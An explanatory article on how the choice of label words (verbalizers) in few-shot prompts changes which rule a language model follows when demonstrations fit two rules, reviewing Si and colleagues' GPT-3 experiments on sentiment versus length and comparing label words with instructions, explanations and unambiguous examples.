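# Label words as hints in few-shot prompting: how the choice of verbalizer changes what a language model predicts

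## What is a verbalizer, and how does a language model classify with one?

A language model can sort texts into classes without any training on the task. The user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples followed by an unlabelled text, and takes the model's next word as the answer. Each class therefore needs a name, which the user chooses. This name is called a label word, even if it is a digit or a short phrase. A verbalizer is the mapping from each class to its label word.

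The table below shows one small prompt about film reviews, written with three different verbalizers so that only the label words change.

| Review | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful from start to finish. | 1 | positive | short |
| The plot wanders for two hours, none of the jokes land, and by the end I no longer cared who had stolen the painting. | 0 | negative | long |
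| I laughed all the way home. | 1 | positive | short |
| I had high hopes for this one, but the lead actor mumbles, the music drowns out the rest, and the last half hour makes no sense. | 0 | negative | long |
| Dull and badly acted. | ? | ? | ? |

Both favourable reviews are short and both complaints are long. The last review is a short complaint. A person working from version B would answer "negative" and group it with the other complaints, while the same person working from version C would answer "short" and group it with the praise. With version A, the person would have to guess whether the labels stand for sentiment or length.

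### The decision rule

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could perform tasks by continuing a prompt that contained examples, typically 10 to 100. Each labelled example is called a demonstration, and the procedure is called in-context learning. The model performs the task from the prompt, and its weights don't change.

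Two ingredients turn a dataset into such a prompt. The template is the fixed text around each input and its label. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used about the plainest one possible: the word "Input:", then the text, then "Label:". The verbalizer, written v, supplies what follows "Label:" in each demonstration. The test input comes last, and the prompt breaks off exactly where its label word would stand. The predicted class is then

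argmax over y of p( v(y) | demonstrations, test input )

To classify an input, we look up the probability the model assigns to each class's label word as the continuation of the prompt, and choose the class whose word is most probable.

The probabilities below are invented examples of what a model might produce for the three versions of the opening prompt. The two short, favourable reviews are in class 1, and the two long complaints are in class 0.

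| Label words (class 0 / class 1) | p(word for class 0) | p(word for class 1) | All other tokens | Class 0, normalised | Class 1, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| negative / positive | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| long / short | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last two columns show each label word's probability divided by the total for the label words only. In the second row that total is 0.36, and 0.30 / 0.36 is about 0.83. The remaining probability belongs to tokens such as "bad" or a capitalised "Negative", which are left out because the verbalizer doesn't map them to a class. Normalising divides both scores by the same number, so it changes neither their ratio nor which class wins. In this row "negative" is five times as probable as "positive" before and after normalising. If "negative" is the right answer, the margin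 is the natural logarithm of five, about 1.6 nats. In this made-up example, the model assigns the review to class 0 with the first two verbalizers and to class 1 with the third.

Label words of more than one token complicate the scoring. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of each label's tokens, then normalises over the candidate labels. The paper says this normalisation makes labels of different lengths comparable, but that seems overstated. A three-token label's score is still a product of three probabilities, while a one-token label's is a single probability, and dividing both by the same total does not remove that difference. For most of their multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues instead compared likelihood per token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges the labels as a branching tree. With labels such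 as "card_arrived", "card_declined" and "cash_transferred", the model first divides its probability between "card" and "cash", then between the continuations that remain possible, so the labels' probabilities always add up to 1. The tree gives the same result as normalising over the candidate labels when every label word is one token, but with longer label words the choice of method can change the prediction.

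### Filling a blank, and the origin of the term

Schick and Schütze (2020) introduced the term "verbalizer" in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. It is part of pattern-exploiting training, a method that recasts classification as filling in a blank. A template, which they call a "pattern", turns the input into a text with exactly one gap. The verbalizer gives each class a different single word from the model's vocabulary. For restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars, one pattern added "All in all, it was ___." after the review, and the verbalizer mapped the five ratings to "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".

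Their model, RoBERTa, is a masked language model. It was trained to restore hidden words, and it uses the text on both sides of a gap, so another of their patterns could open with "It was ___." and put the review afterwards. With that pattern, a GPT-type model, which works from left to right, would have to predict the label word before reaching the review, so its template has to end where the label word belongs. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) calls texts with a gap "cloze prompts" and texts to continue "prefix prompts".

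Pattern-exploiting training also changes the model. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) call the core of this technique prompt-based fine-tuning. They turn a review such as "No reason to watch it." into "No reason to watch it. It was ___." and adjust the model's weights, usually on 16 examples per class, to make the correct word, "great" or "terrible", the more likely one to fill the blank. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a randomly initialized output layer, which has 2,048 parameters for two classes on the large version of RoBERTa. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no parameters and starts from what the model already associates with those two words.

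Findings about label words in fine-tuning may not hold for in-context learning, and vice versa. Fine-tuning can gradually teach the model a new use for a badly chosen word by updating its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has to pick up the new use from the demonstrations in a single prompt.

### Two places where a label word acts

In an in-context prompt, the model reads a label word after every demonstration. Each label word is also a candidate answer, and the decision rule compares its probability with those of the other candidates. Experiments can separate these two roles.

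When there are no demonstrations, the label words serve only to score the classes. Schick and Schütze applied their patterns to news articles without giving the model any labelled examples. The label words were "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech", and they appeared in the input only by coincidence. Accuracy still averaged 69.5% across the patterns, compared with 25% for random guessing. Label words unrelated to the news could not have produced this result. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, applies the same logic to models that take images. A right answer may come from earlier training or from the demonstrations when the names are natural, such as "cat", but it can only come from the demonstrations when they are arbitrary, such as "blorp", so a model without demonstrations has to guess.

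*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested the reading role with a task that asked models to name an animal from a description ("barks, fetches sticks"). Each of the eight demonstrations carried a nonsense label drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The labels were assigned at random, so there was no rule to learn. Four models still put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog". Reading the labels had determined which words counted as answers, regardless of the input. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to much larger ones. Even in this experiment, a third or more of the probability lay outside the label set, which is a practical reason to normalise over label words.

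### Reading the answer from base and instruction-tuned models

The decision rule assumes that the next word will be a label word. This is a fair assumption for a base model, which is trained only to predict text, after a run of lines ending in "Label: positive" or "Label: negative". An instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to follow requests, may instead begin with "The review is...". The scores for "positive" and "negative" at that first position are then for words the model was not about to produce there. Si and colleagues tested one GPT-3 model of each type, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

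*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking label probabilities made sense for base models because their free-form completions were hard to interpret. For instruction-tuned models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores on multiple-choice questions "heavily" misrepresent the written answers. Those questions used option letters, and demonstrations with a fixed format may narrow the gap, but the same problem could affect any study that scores a chat model by its first token.

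Researchers currently work around the problem. In *System1-Arena* (2026), the prompt tells the model to reply with only the label, and the researchers read the label probabilities at the start of the reply. They count "Yes" and "yes" together. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning first, so for that model they read the probabilities after the reasoning ends.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then use the verbalizer to map its words to a class. *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul, 2023) defines a verbalizer in this direction, as a translation of the model's output into a predicted class. If each label word is one token and the model always writes its most probable token, this method gives the same class as scoring the label words whenever the written token is a label word. Otherwise, the written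 answer matches no class, though scoring still returns one.

### Semantic, neutral and flipped labels

A semantic verbalizer uses label words whose meaning relates to the intended task, such as "negative" and "positive" for sentiment. Neutral labels, such as 0 and 1 or "foo" and "bar", have no meaning related to the task. Flipped labels are meaningful words attached to the wrong classes in every demonstration, so each favourable review is labelled "negative" and each complaint "positive".

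Whether a verbalizer is semantic depends on the intended task. "Short" and "long" are semantic labels for a length task but misleading ones for a sentiment task. Early users of in-context learning already preferred meaningful labels. In two-class tasks, Brown and colleagues gave the options names like "True" and "False" rather than 0 and 1. The effects of the template and the verbalizer can also be hard to separate. When Si and colleagues steered a model towards length, they used "short" and "long" as labels but also put the question "Length?" before them, so part of any effect could come from the question.

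A clean comparison changes only the label words. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) makes one using twelve demonstrations and four versions of each prompt, with different labels: "foo" and "bar", the rare strings "zorp" and "quil", the concept's own words ("animal" and "food"), and those same words swapped. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, similarly compares semantic, inverted and abstract labels.

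Flipped labels keep the link between input and class that random labels destroy, because the labels are swapped the same way every time. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines them as a fixed permutation of the label set. With two classes the permutation is a swap, and with three it can be a cycle, such as "entailment" to "neutral" to "contradiction" and back to "entailment". A system that ignored the meanings of words would sort test inputs equally well with semantic, neutral or flipped labels, since the demonstrations fall into the same groups each time. Differences between the conditions therefore have to come from the label words, though not always from their meaning, because models assign higher probabilities to some tokens whatever the input. Researchers often calibrate the scores for this reason. Flipping also makes "accuracy" ambiguous, because an answer can't match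 both the true class and the pattern in the prompt.

### Why a few demonstrations leave the task open

Schick and Schütze give an example in which two labelled texts are not enough to determine the label of a third. In the first text, labelled *l*, the writer calls a pizza the best ever. In the second, labelled *l′*, the writer complains that better sushi is available for half the price. The third text reads "Pizza was average. Not worth the price." Its label should be *l* if the labels indicate whether a text is about pizza, and *l′* if they indicate whether it is about price.

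Adding demonstrations quickly reduces accidental matches between features and labels. A feature that is unrelated to the task and splits texts evenly, such as whether a review has an odd number of words, has a 1 in 8 chance of perfectly matching the labels of four demonstrations, in one direction or the other. With 16 demonstrations, the chance is 1 in 32,768. But many features are related to the task. If nine in ten favourable reviews are short and nine in ten complaints are long, then 16 random demonstrations all fit the length rule with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%. If two features always occur together in the source of the examples, adding more demonstrations from that source will never separate them.

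Si and colleagues deliberately created this last situation. In one of their prompts, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so either sentiment or topic could explain all the labels. They used 16 demonstrations, citing the limited length of prompts. Rostami notes that prompts can now hold hundreds or thousands, but someone still has to label them, and the extra demonstrations help only if they include cases where the rules would give different labels.

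Schick and Schütze resolved the pizza puzzle by describing the task. Anyone who knows that the task is to decide whether a text mentions prices can label the third text immediately. Naming the two classes "price" and "other" would convey much the same information through the label words.

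## Can label words decide which task the model performs when the examples fit two?

Si and colleagues tested whether informative class names can determine which of two tasks a language model performs. They wrote prompts whose examples fit two rules equally well and recorded which rule the model followed when the labels were 0 and 1. Then they replaced the digits with words that pointed to one of the rules.

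### Rules that agree in the prompt and disagree in the test

Every experiment involves two competing properties of a text, which Si and colleagues write as functions, h₁ and h₂, that return 0 or 1. The function h₁ represents the property that the dataset was meant to record, such as whether a review is favourable. The function h₂ represents another property, such as whether the review is short. Demonstrations are underspecified when both functions return the correct label for every demonstration. Each prompt contains 16 demonstrations in random order. Both functions return 0 for eight of the texts and 1 for the other eight.

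The two rules disagree on all 1,200 test inputs. For half of them h₁ returns 0 and h₂ returns 1, and for the other half it is the reverse, so every answer matches exactly one rule. An ordinary test set would hide which rule the model was following. For example, if most of the favourable reviews were also short, a model that sorted by length would score well on sentiment.

The complaint "Dull and badly acted." from the opening example has four words, below the 40-word boundary between short and long reviews. If short reviews are class 1, the sentiment rule puts the complaint in class 0 and the length rule puts it in class 1. With the invented probabilities given earlier, the model answers 0 when the label words are 0 and 1, so the item counts for sentiment. When the label words are "long" and "short", it answers "short", the name of class 1, so the same item counts for length. The size of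 the lead doesn't matter, so 0.48 against 0.42 counts as much as 0.90 against 0.01.

The h-accuracy of a rule h is the share of test inputs on which the model's predicted class, f(x), matches the rule:

h-accuracy = (number of test inputs with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test inputs)

If the model's predictions match sentiment on 900 of the 1,200 reviews, its h-accuracy is 75% for sentiment and 25% for length. The two figures always add up to 100%. If h-accuracy is consistently higher for one rule, the model has a feature bias, meaning it tends to follow that rule when the demonstrations fit both.

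A score of 50% means no preference, but a model can reach it in several ways. It might follow each rule half the time, guess, or sort by some third property. It might even answer "1" every time, since each rule returns 1 for half of the test inputs. Suppose a model follows length on a share *a* of the inputs, follows sentiment on a share *b*, and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses will agree with length by luck, so

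h-accuracy for length = a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

The measure therefore gives the difference between *a* and *b*, but not either share. This matters a lot in the middle of the range but little near 0% or 100%, where one rule must account for almost every answer.

### Which rule wins when the labels are 0 and 1

Si and colleagues tested the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 in January 2023. Smaller models often did no better than chance on the harder tasks. For each pair of rules, the researchers drew three sets of demonstrations, calibrated the scores and averaged the results.

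They used four kinds of text. The reviews came from IMDb, a film site, and Yelp, a site for restaurants and other services. The online comments came from CivilComments, a dataset with toxicity ratings. MultiNLI has sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The table gives the average agreement with each dataset's own task across all the rival rules.

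| Data | Dataset's own task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Online comments | toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| MultiNLI | implication | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| BoolQ | answer to the question | 38.2% | 73.4% |

On reviews, both models usually followed sentiment rather than the competing feature. When that feature was length, 98.4% of davinci's answers and 98.6% of text-davinci-002's followed sentiment. The shares were about the same when it was the final punctuation mark, and slightly lower when it was the presence of a word such as "food" or the use of words in capitals. The two features were close only when davinci could sort reviews by sentiment or by source. Sentiment then matched 56.1% of its answers, compared with 92.4% of text-davinci-002's. For davinci, the base model, whether a review was about a film or a restaurant was almost as good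 a basis for sorting as whether it was positive or negative.

The toxicity averages are near 50% in both models, and Si and colleagues conclude that the models may have no strong bias in this setting. That conclusion fits text-davinci-002 for every rival rule, including the gender, race or religion a comment mentions. But davinci, the base model, leaned clearly towards two rules despite its average, following length on 63.4% of the comments and capital letters on 67.6%. Where both rules stay near 50%, the formula above applies, and we can't tell whether a model switches between two properties or uses neither.

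The two models behaved differently on MultiNLI and BoolQ. The base model's predictions matched the rival rules more often, especially when the rival rule was based on genre. It sorted 88.5% of those MultiNLI pairs by whether they came from government documents or another genre, such as fiction. The instruction-tuned model favored the dataset's own task over every rival. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

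### The effect of "short" and "long"

Choosing between length and sentiment is a severe test for label words, because length had almost no influence under neutral labels. Si and colleagues replaced the labels 0 and 1 with "short" and "long", while the demonstrations still fitted both rules. The share of predictions that followed length rose from 1.6% to 69.3% in davinci and, across 1,200 reviews, from 1.4% to 72.3% in the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

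Three samples of demonstrations are few, but a change of about 70 points in both models is hard to attribute to chance in the sampling. In both models, the change was also larger than the one from replacing half of the demonstrations with reviews whose labels fit only the length rule.

The new labels still left more than a quarter of the answers in agreement with sentiment. By the formula, length now led by 44.6 percentage points in text-davinci-002, where sentiment had led by 97.2. Some of the remaining agreement with sentiment may come from errors in judging length. For example, a favourable review of 45 words belongs to class 1 by sentiment and class 0 by length. If the model sorts by length but misjudges the review as short, it will answer "short", the name of class 1, and the item will count for sentiment. With only two classes, every such error counts as agreement with sentiment, so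 the 72.3% agreement with length may understate how often the model was sorting by length.

Si and colleagues tested label words only against a rule the models strongly favoured, and a pair of words pulled both models away from it. They did not report results for "positive" and "negative" on the reviews because agreement with sentiment was already close to its maximum, which left no room to measure how much such words add to a rule the model already follows.

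### The added question

The words "short" and "long" did not act alone, since the question "Length?" stood in front of them. In the appendix, which lists all their verbalizers, Si and colleagues explain that some properties are hard to name in a word or two, and that for these they put a short question before the label words. A demonstration would then end in something like "Length? short". The question names the property outright, and if it precedes every label word, it occurs 17 times in a prompt with 16 demonstrations and one test input. The headline result therefore compares two prompts that differ in two ways. For text-davinci-002, agreement with length was:

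| | Labels 0 and 1 | Labels "long" and "short" |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 1.4% | not reported |
| "Length?" before the label | not reported | 72.3% |

Results for the two missing combinations would show how much of the rise comes from the label words. The words would account for little of it if "Length?" followed by 1 or 0 also gave 70%, and for nearly all of it if "short" and "long" gave 70% without the question.

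The same study's cleanest evidence that label words can change the rule a model follows comes from BoolQ, where the only change was to replace the labels 0 and 1 with "no" and "yes". Agreement with the correct answer rose from 38.2% to 68.8% in davinci and from 73.4% to 81.4% in text-davinci-002. For toxicity, implication and every rival rule, the prompts also had a question before the label words. Sentiment had no such question, but there are no results for it. BoolQ is an easy case, because "yes" and "no" are the normal replies to the question already in the input, and the words reinforced the dataset's own task.

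On the reviews, Si and colleagues tried to steer the models towards capital letters with the question "Uppercase words?" and the labels "yes" and "no", which name no property. In text-davinci-002, agreement with the capital-letter rule rose only from 1.6% to 12.8%. This suggests that a question has limited effect without informative label words. But models may simply find capitals harder to use than length, so this result can't fill the missing cells of the table.

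A smaller problem is that Si and colleagues describe the mapping inconsistently. In the main text, they give "short" as the word for class 0 and "long" as the word for class 1, but they reverse this in their list of verbalizers and in the instructions and explanations they wrote for the same rule. The main text is probably wrong. The mapping determines whether the short reviews in the prompt were favourable or unfavourable, and the effect could differ between the two arrangements. It would be far more serious if the words were attached to the wrong reviews, with "long" on the short ones. Agreement of about 70% in both models makes that unlikely, and anyone should be able to check it in the public code.

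### Why a name could outweigh sixteen examples

It may seem odd that two words, even with a question, had more effect than a change in half of the demonstrations. One way to make sense of it is to treat in-context learning as inference about which task produced the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, develop this view mathematically. Each task has a prior probability, which reflects how common it was in training, and each demonstration shifts the odds between tasks. For length and sentiment, and on the assumption that the reviews themselves are equally likely under either task, we can write

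log odds(length : sentiment) = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, length) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, sentiment) ]

where xᵢ is the i-th review in the prompt and yᵢ its label. When the labels are neutral and the demonstrations underspecified, both rules make every label equally probable. Each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The prior odds then decide the outcome.

Tong and colleagues built a small arithmetic version of this situation. The possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. The demonstration "0, 0 gives 0" fits all three tasks, so it contributes no evidence however often it occurs. An example such as "3, 2 gives 5" fits only addition. With 5% noise in the answers, each example that separates all three tasks contributes 5.4 nats of evidence on average, enough to multiply the odds in favour of addition by more than 200.

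An instruction adds another term to the sum, based on how often it accompanies one task compared with the other. Label words could add a term in the same way, although Tong and colleagues don't vary them. People who sort texts by length often call the classes "short" and "long", and people who sort by sentiment hardly ever do, so these labels favour length even when every demonstration fits both rules. The prior odds still count, which would explain why a hint can shift a model strongly, but not completely, towards one task.

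The same theory predicts that if a writer copies one instruction into every demonstration, the copies should count as one piece of evidence. In a further experiment, Tong and colleagues made every demonstration "0, 0 gives 0", so only the instructions could identify the task. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, some on prompts with copied instructions and others on prompts with independently chosen ones. The first group gained nothing measurable from extra copies, while the second responded more strongly as the number of distinct instructions grew. By analogy, eight occurrences of "short" in a prompt would amount to much less than eight separate hints. The analogy with GPT-3 is loose, because these networks had only two layers and learned only this arithmetic.

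### When the examples themselves settle the task

A model can still infer the intended rule from examples with neutral labels if some of the examples fit only that rule. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, using template sentences that each carry two features. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The labels are X and Y, assigned to the classes at random for each prompt, so they give no hint about the rule.

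With one example of each class and an instruction that didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Once the instruction named the category, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks and the best instruction-tuned models came close, but davinci still did poorly. People had feature biases too. When the category was negation ("may" against "may not"), they scored 100% even without being told the category. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people and that the models lacked this bias.

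Another experiment used up to 20 examples in which the two features varied separately, so the wrong rule eventually failed. Text-davinci-002 was better than the human participants at finding the right rule. Every model still did much worse than an ideal learner, which would stop making mistakes once the examples had ruled out one of the features. Davinci did worse than curie, a smaller base model, so size alone did not produce the skill.

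Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and did better over the first eight examples. A control model, fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve, so the gain came from practice with ambiguous prompts. This gives some support to the idea that instruction tuning caused the differences between the base and instruction-tuned models in the tests by Si and colleagues.

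In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same meaningless labels for three competing rules. Each of their sentences has a sentiment, a topic and a location. Depending on the prompt, "RqF" can stand for positive, science or Asia, "IwZ" for neutral, sports or Europe, and "SdK" for negative, arts or Africa.

Three of the example sentences show how the possible rules narrow from topic, sentiment and location to one. The first, about a groundbreaking discovery by Japanese scientists, has the label "RqF", which fits all three rules. The second, about a scientific paper from Finland, has the label "IwZ". Topic can't be the rule, because both sentences are about science but have different labels. The third, about an astronomy workshop in Ethiopia, has the label "SdK". It is as neutral in tone as the Finnish sentence but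 has a different label, which rules out sentiment and leaves location.

As the number of examples grew, the model's answers fit the true rule much better than the other two. The scoring was lenient because Wang and colleagues counted a token as correct if it was among the model's five most probable. With only three labels, a model could get credit without clearly favoring one. But they also gave the wrong rules an advantage by matching labels to classes in whichever way best fit the model's answers. The gap between the rules' scores is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

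Together with the review experiments, these results suggest that label words matter most when a user has no examples on which the two competing rules give different labels.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the sentiment-versus-length test on a model from 2025 or 2026, with or without the added question. The figures of 69.3% and 72.3% come from two models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how strongly a current model would respond to the same labels.

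Recent work covers parts of the problem. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* changes only the label words, on Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama models, but each prompt demonstrates a single concept, with no competing rule. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies length as an unintended cue in demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses translation examples that fit two tasks, such as "university" paired with 大学, which is correct in both Japanese and Chinese.

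Models still score lower when the examples are ambiguous. Tong and colleagues tested two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on prompts whose example pairs fit several rules and on prompts whose pairs fit only one. In a task that involved naming the sport that went with a country, the larger model scored 26.5% on the ambiguous prompts and 42.1% on the clear ones when given two examples. With eight examples, the scores were 20.2% and 60.2%. As the theory predicts, extra examples helped only when they identified the rule. A second task, which matched companies with people, followed this pattern less closely. The smaller model improved from 73.5% to 82.0% even with ambiguous examples, though it reached 99.0% with clear ones.

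A preference for one rule can also be as lopsided as it was in GPT-3. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) includes a test with pairs of numbers. The examples "[2, 5] gives 2" and "[4, 3] gives 4" fit both "choose the first number" and "choose the even number". After examples like these, the model never chose the even number when that was the intended answer. Reversing the second pair, so that "[3, 4] gives 4", rules out the first-number rule, and accuracy with such unambiguous examples was 94%. The model could therefore do the even-number task but didn't select it when the examples also fit the other rule. The answers were numbers from the input, so there were no class names that might have favored one rule.

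In models that take images, even examples that rule out the competing cue may have little effect. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) used pictures in which two cues conflict and gave each model five solved examples whose answers all followed one of them. The examples barely changed which cue the models used. To find out why, the researchers asked the models to describe each of the five examples and state the rule behind the answers. For one type of picture, which combined the amplitude component of one object with the phase component of another, the models described only the object that supplied the phase. A label word for the other object would have named something missing from the models' descriptions.

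## When does the hint fail, and how does it compare with instructions?

Si and colleagues chose a pair of label words for each rival rule. In the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, some pairs made the model follow the rival rule almost every time, and others had almost no effect. The pair for length fell between these extremes. The table shows six cases, each with the question that came before the label words.

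| Data | Rival rule | Question and label words | Agreement with labels 0 and 1 | Agreement with label words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | film site or restaurant site | "Source?" movie / other | 7.6% | 99.5% |
| BoolQ | question uses "is/was" or "do/does/did" | "Question word?" be / do | 20.3% | 99.9% |
| Reviews | length | "Length?" short / long | 1.4% | 72.3% |
| Reviews | words in capitals | "Uppercase words?" yes / no | 1.6% | 12.8% |
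| Reviews | final punctuation mark | "End punctuation?" other / period | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| MultiNLI | word overlap | "Overlap?" yes / no | 39.2% | 36.1% |

The overlap rule labels each pair by whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Without a hint, the model already agreed with this rule on 39.2% of the pairs, a much higher starting point than for review source. Yet the hint for review source succeeded almost completely, while the hint for overlap slightly lowered agreement.

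### Four ways to specify the task

Si and colleagues compared label words with three other methods that keep the labels 1 and 0, applying each separately to the same kind of ambiguous prompt. The first is an instruction at the start of the prompt that describes the rule and what 1 and 0 stand for. The second is a template explanation between a demonstration's text and its label, as in "The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1." The third replaces half of the 16 demonstrations with unambiguous ones, whose labels fit only the intended rule.

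The table shows the average agreement with the intended rule under neutral labels and how much each method changed it, in percentage points. The averages for the dataset's own task leave out the reviews, where sentiment already dominated.

| | Own task, davinci | Own task, text-davinci-002 | Rival rule, davinci | Rival rule, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
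| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Template explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the demonstrations unambiguous | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Three of these averages don't match the detailed results in the same paper. In those results, the gains from label words for rival rules average about 12.7 points in davinci and 25.3 in text-davinci-002. The reported average gain of 6.9 points from explanations must be a mistake, because explanations raised agreement by at least 8.6 points on each of the three datasets. The correct average is about 11.3 points.

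With or without these corrections, label words had no general advantage over unambiguous demonstrations. Label words were somewhat better at steering text-davinci-002 towards rival rules and somewhat worse in the other three columns. Explanations worked best for steering text-davinci-002 towards rival rules. Instructions worked well in text-davinci-002 but hardly at all in davinci, the base model, which was the clearest difference between the two models.

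Label words raised text-davinci-002's average agreement with the rival rules from 30.5% to only 54.9%, but few individual results were close to that average. With label words, agreement was above 90% for review source, genre, religion and question word, and below 25% for final punctuation, capitals in reviews, the presence of a keyword, sentence length in MultiNLI and word overlap in BoolQ. For any one rule and pair of words, the hint is therefore more likely to mostly succeed or mostly fail than to produce a result near the average.

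### How label words could beat real evidence

On the length test with reviews, label words beat unambiguous demonstrations by a wide margin in text-davinci-002 and by a small one in davinci.

| Agreement with length | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Label words (with "Length?") | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Template explanation | 37.9% | 57.4% |
| Half the demonstrations unambiguous | 64.8% | 23.9% |
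| Instruction | 2.2% | 18.9% |

The 23.9% is strangely low. When eight of the 16 demonstrations in the prompt are unambiguous, length gives the right label for all 16 and sentiment for only eight, which is no better than chance. Text-davinci-002 still answered by sentiment on 76.1% of the test reviews.

This is odd under the account of in-context learning as inference that Tong and colleagues develop. Suppose a learner assumes that one label in ten is wrong. Each unambiguous demonstration then favours length over sentiment by 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats, and eight of them multiply the odds by 9⁸, about 43 million. If the learner were weighing the two rules against each other, only an enormous prior preference for sentiment could outweigh this evidence.

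Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model already knows, and less by working out the relation between inputs and labels. On this view, the unambiguous demonstrations rule out sentiment but don't show what to use instead. The model has to find length among all the properties of a review, and it probably hasn't often seen the task "1 for reviews under 40 words" in training. The labels "short" and "long" name the property directly, as do the explanations, which also beat the unambiguous demonstrations in this model.

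The base model, davinci, fits this account less well. It reached 64.8% from the demonstrations alone, almost as high as with label words, so it could infer the length rule without a statement of it. Training on instructions may have made text-davinci-002 less sensitive to examples. Some support comes from *Watch and Learn* (2026), where researchers trained a vision-language model on the same examples with and without a written statement of the rule. The version given the rule gained less from training, and shuffling the answers in its examples affected it less. But text-davinci-002 also differs from davinci in its pretraining data, and across all rival rules it responded to unambiguous demonstrations about as much as davinci did.

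Si and colleagues applied each method only on its own, so their tests don't show how the methods would combine. Using label words together with unambiguous demonstrations might do much better than using either alone, since the words would identify the rule and the demonstrations would rule out the competing one.

### Why instructions did little for the base model

A base model learns to continue text, and the text that follows a request doesn't always do what was asked. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) makes the general point that next-token training does not guarantee that a model will follow an instruction or infer the intended task.

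Label words require less of the model than instructions do. They appear where the model makes its prediction, so after a short text and "Length?", "short" is a natural next word even for a model that was never trained to follow instructions. An instruction with the labels 1 and 0 also requires the model to track what each number means across 16 demonstrations. For reviews, the length instruction made this harder than necessary, because the model had to predict whether a review was longer than 40 words, but 1 was assigned to the shorter ones.

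In one case the instruction backfired. With neutral labels, davinci's predictions agreed with review source on 43.9% of the test reviews. When the prompt included an instruction to predict the source, agreement fell to 22.4%, and agreement with sentiment rose by the same amount. This is possibly because a passage beginning "Given a review, you need to predict" usually introduces a sentiment task, and those opening words influenced the model more than the rest of the sentence.

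Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model can switch between features on request either. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) told instruction-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters which feature of a text to use or ignore. One test pitted the implication task in MultiNLI against genre. Models that saw four examples with the same instruction followed it far less well than models fine-tuned on such instructions. The fine-tuned models also coped with paraphrased instructions and, in questions about social stereotypes, with features not covered in fine-tuning. The genre comparison is somewhat unfair to the few-shot models, because the pairing of genres with labels was arbitrary and they had only four examples to learn it from, while the fine-tuned models had a whole training set.

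Instructions and demonstrations may also work through partly different components of a model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examined attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. The researchers selected the heads that mattered most under one method and combined them with activity recorded under the other. The resulting task summaries produced lower accuracy than summaries whose heads and activity came from the same method. A model could therefore respond well to one method and poorly to the other, as davinci did.

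### Is the existing preference too strong?

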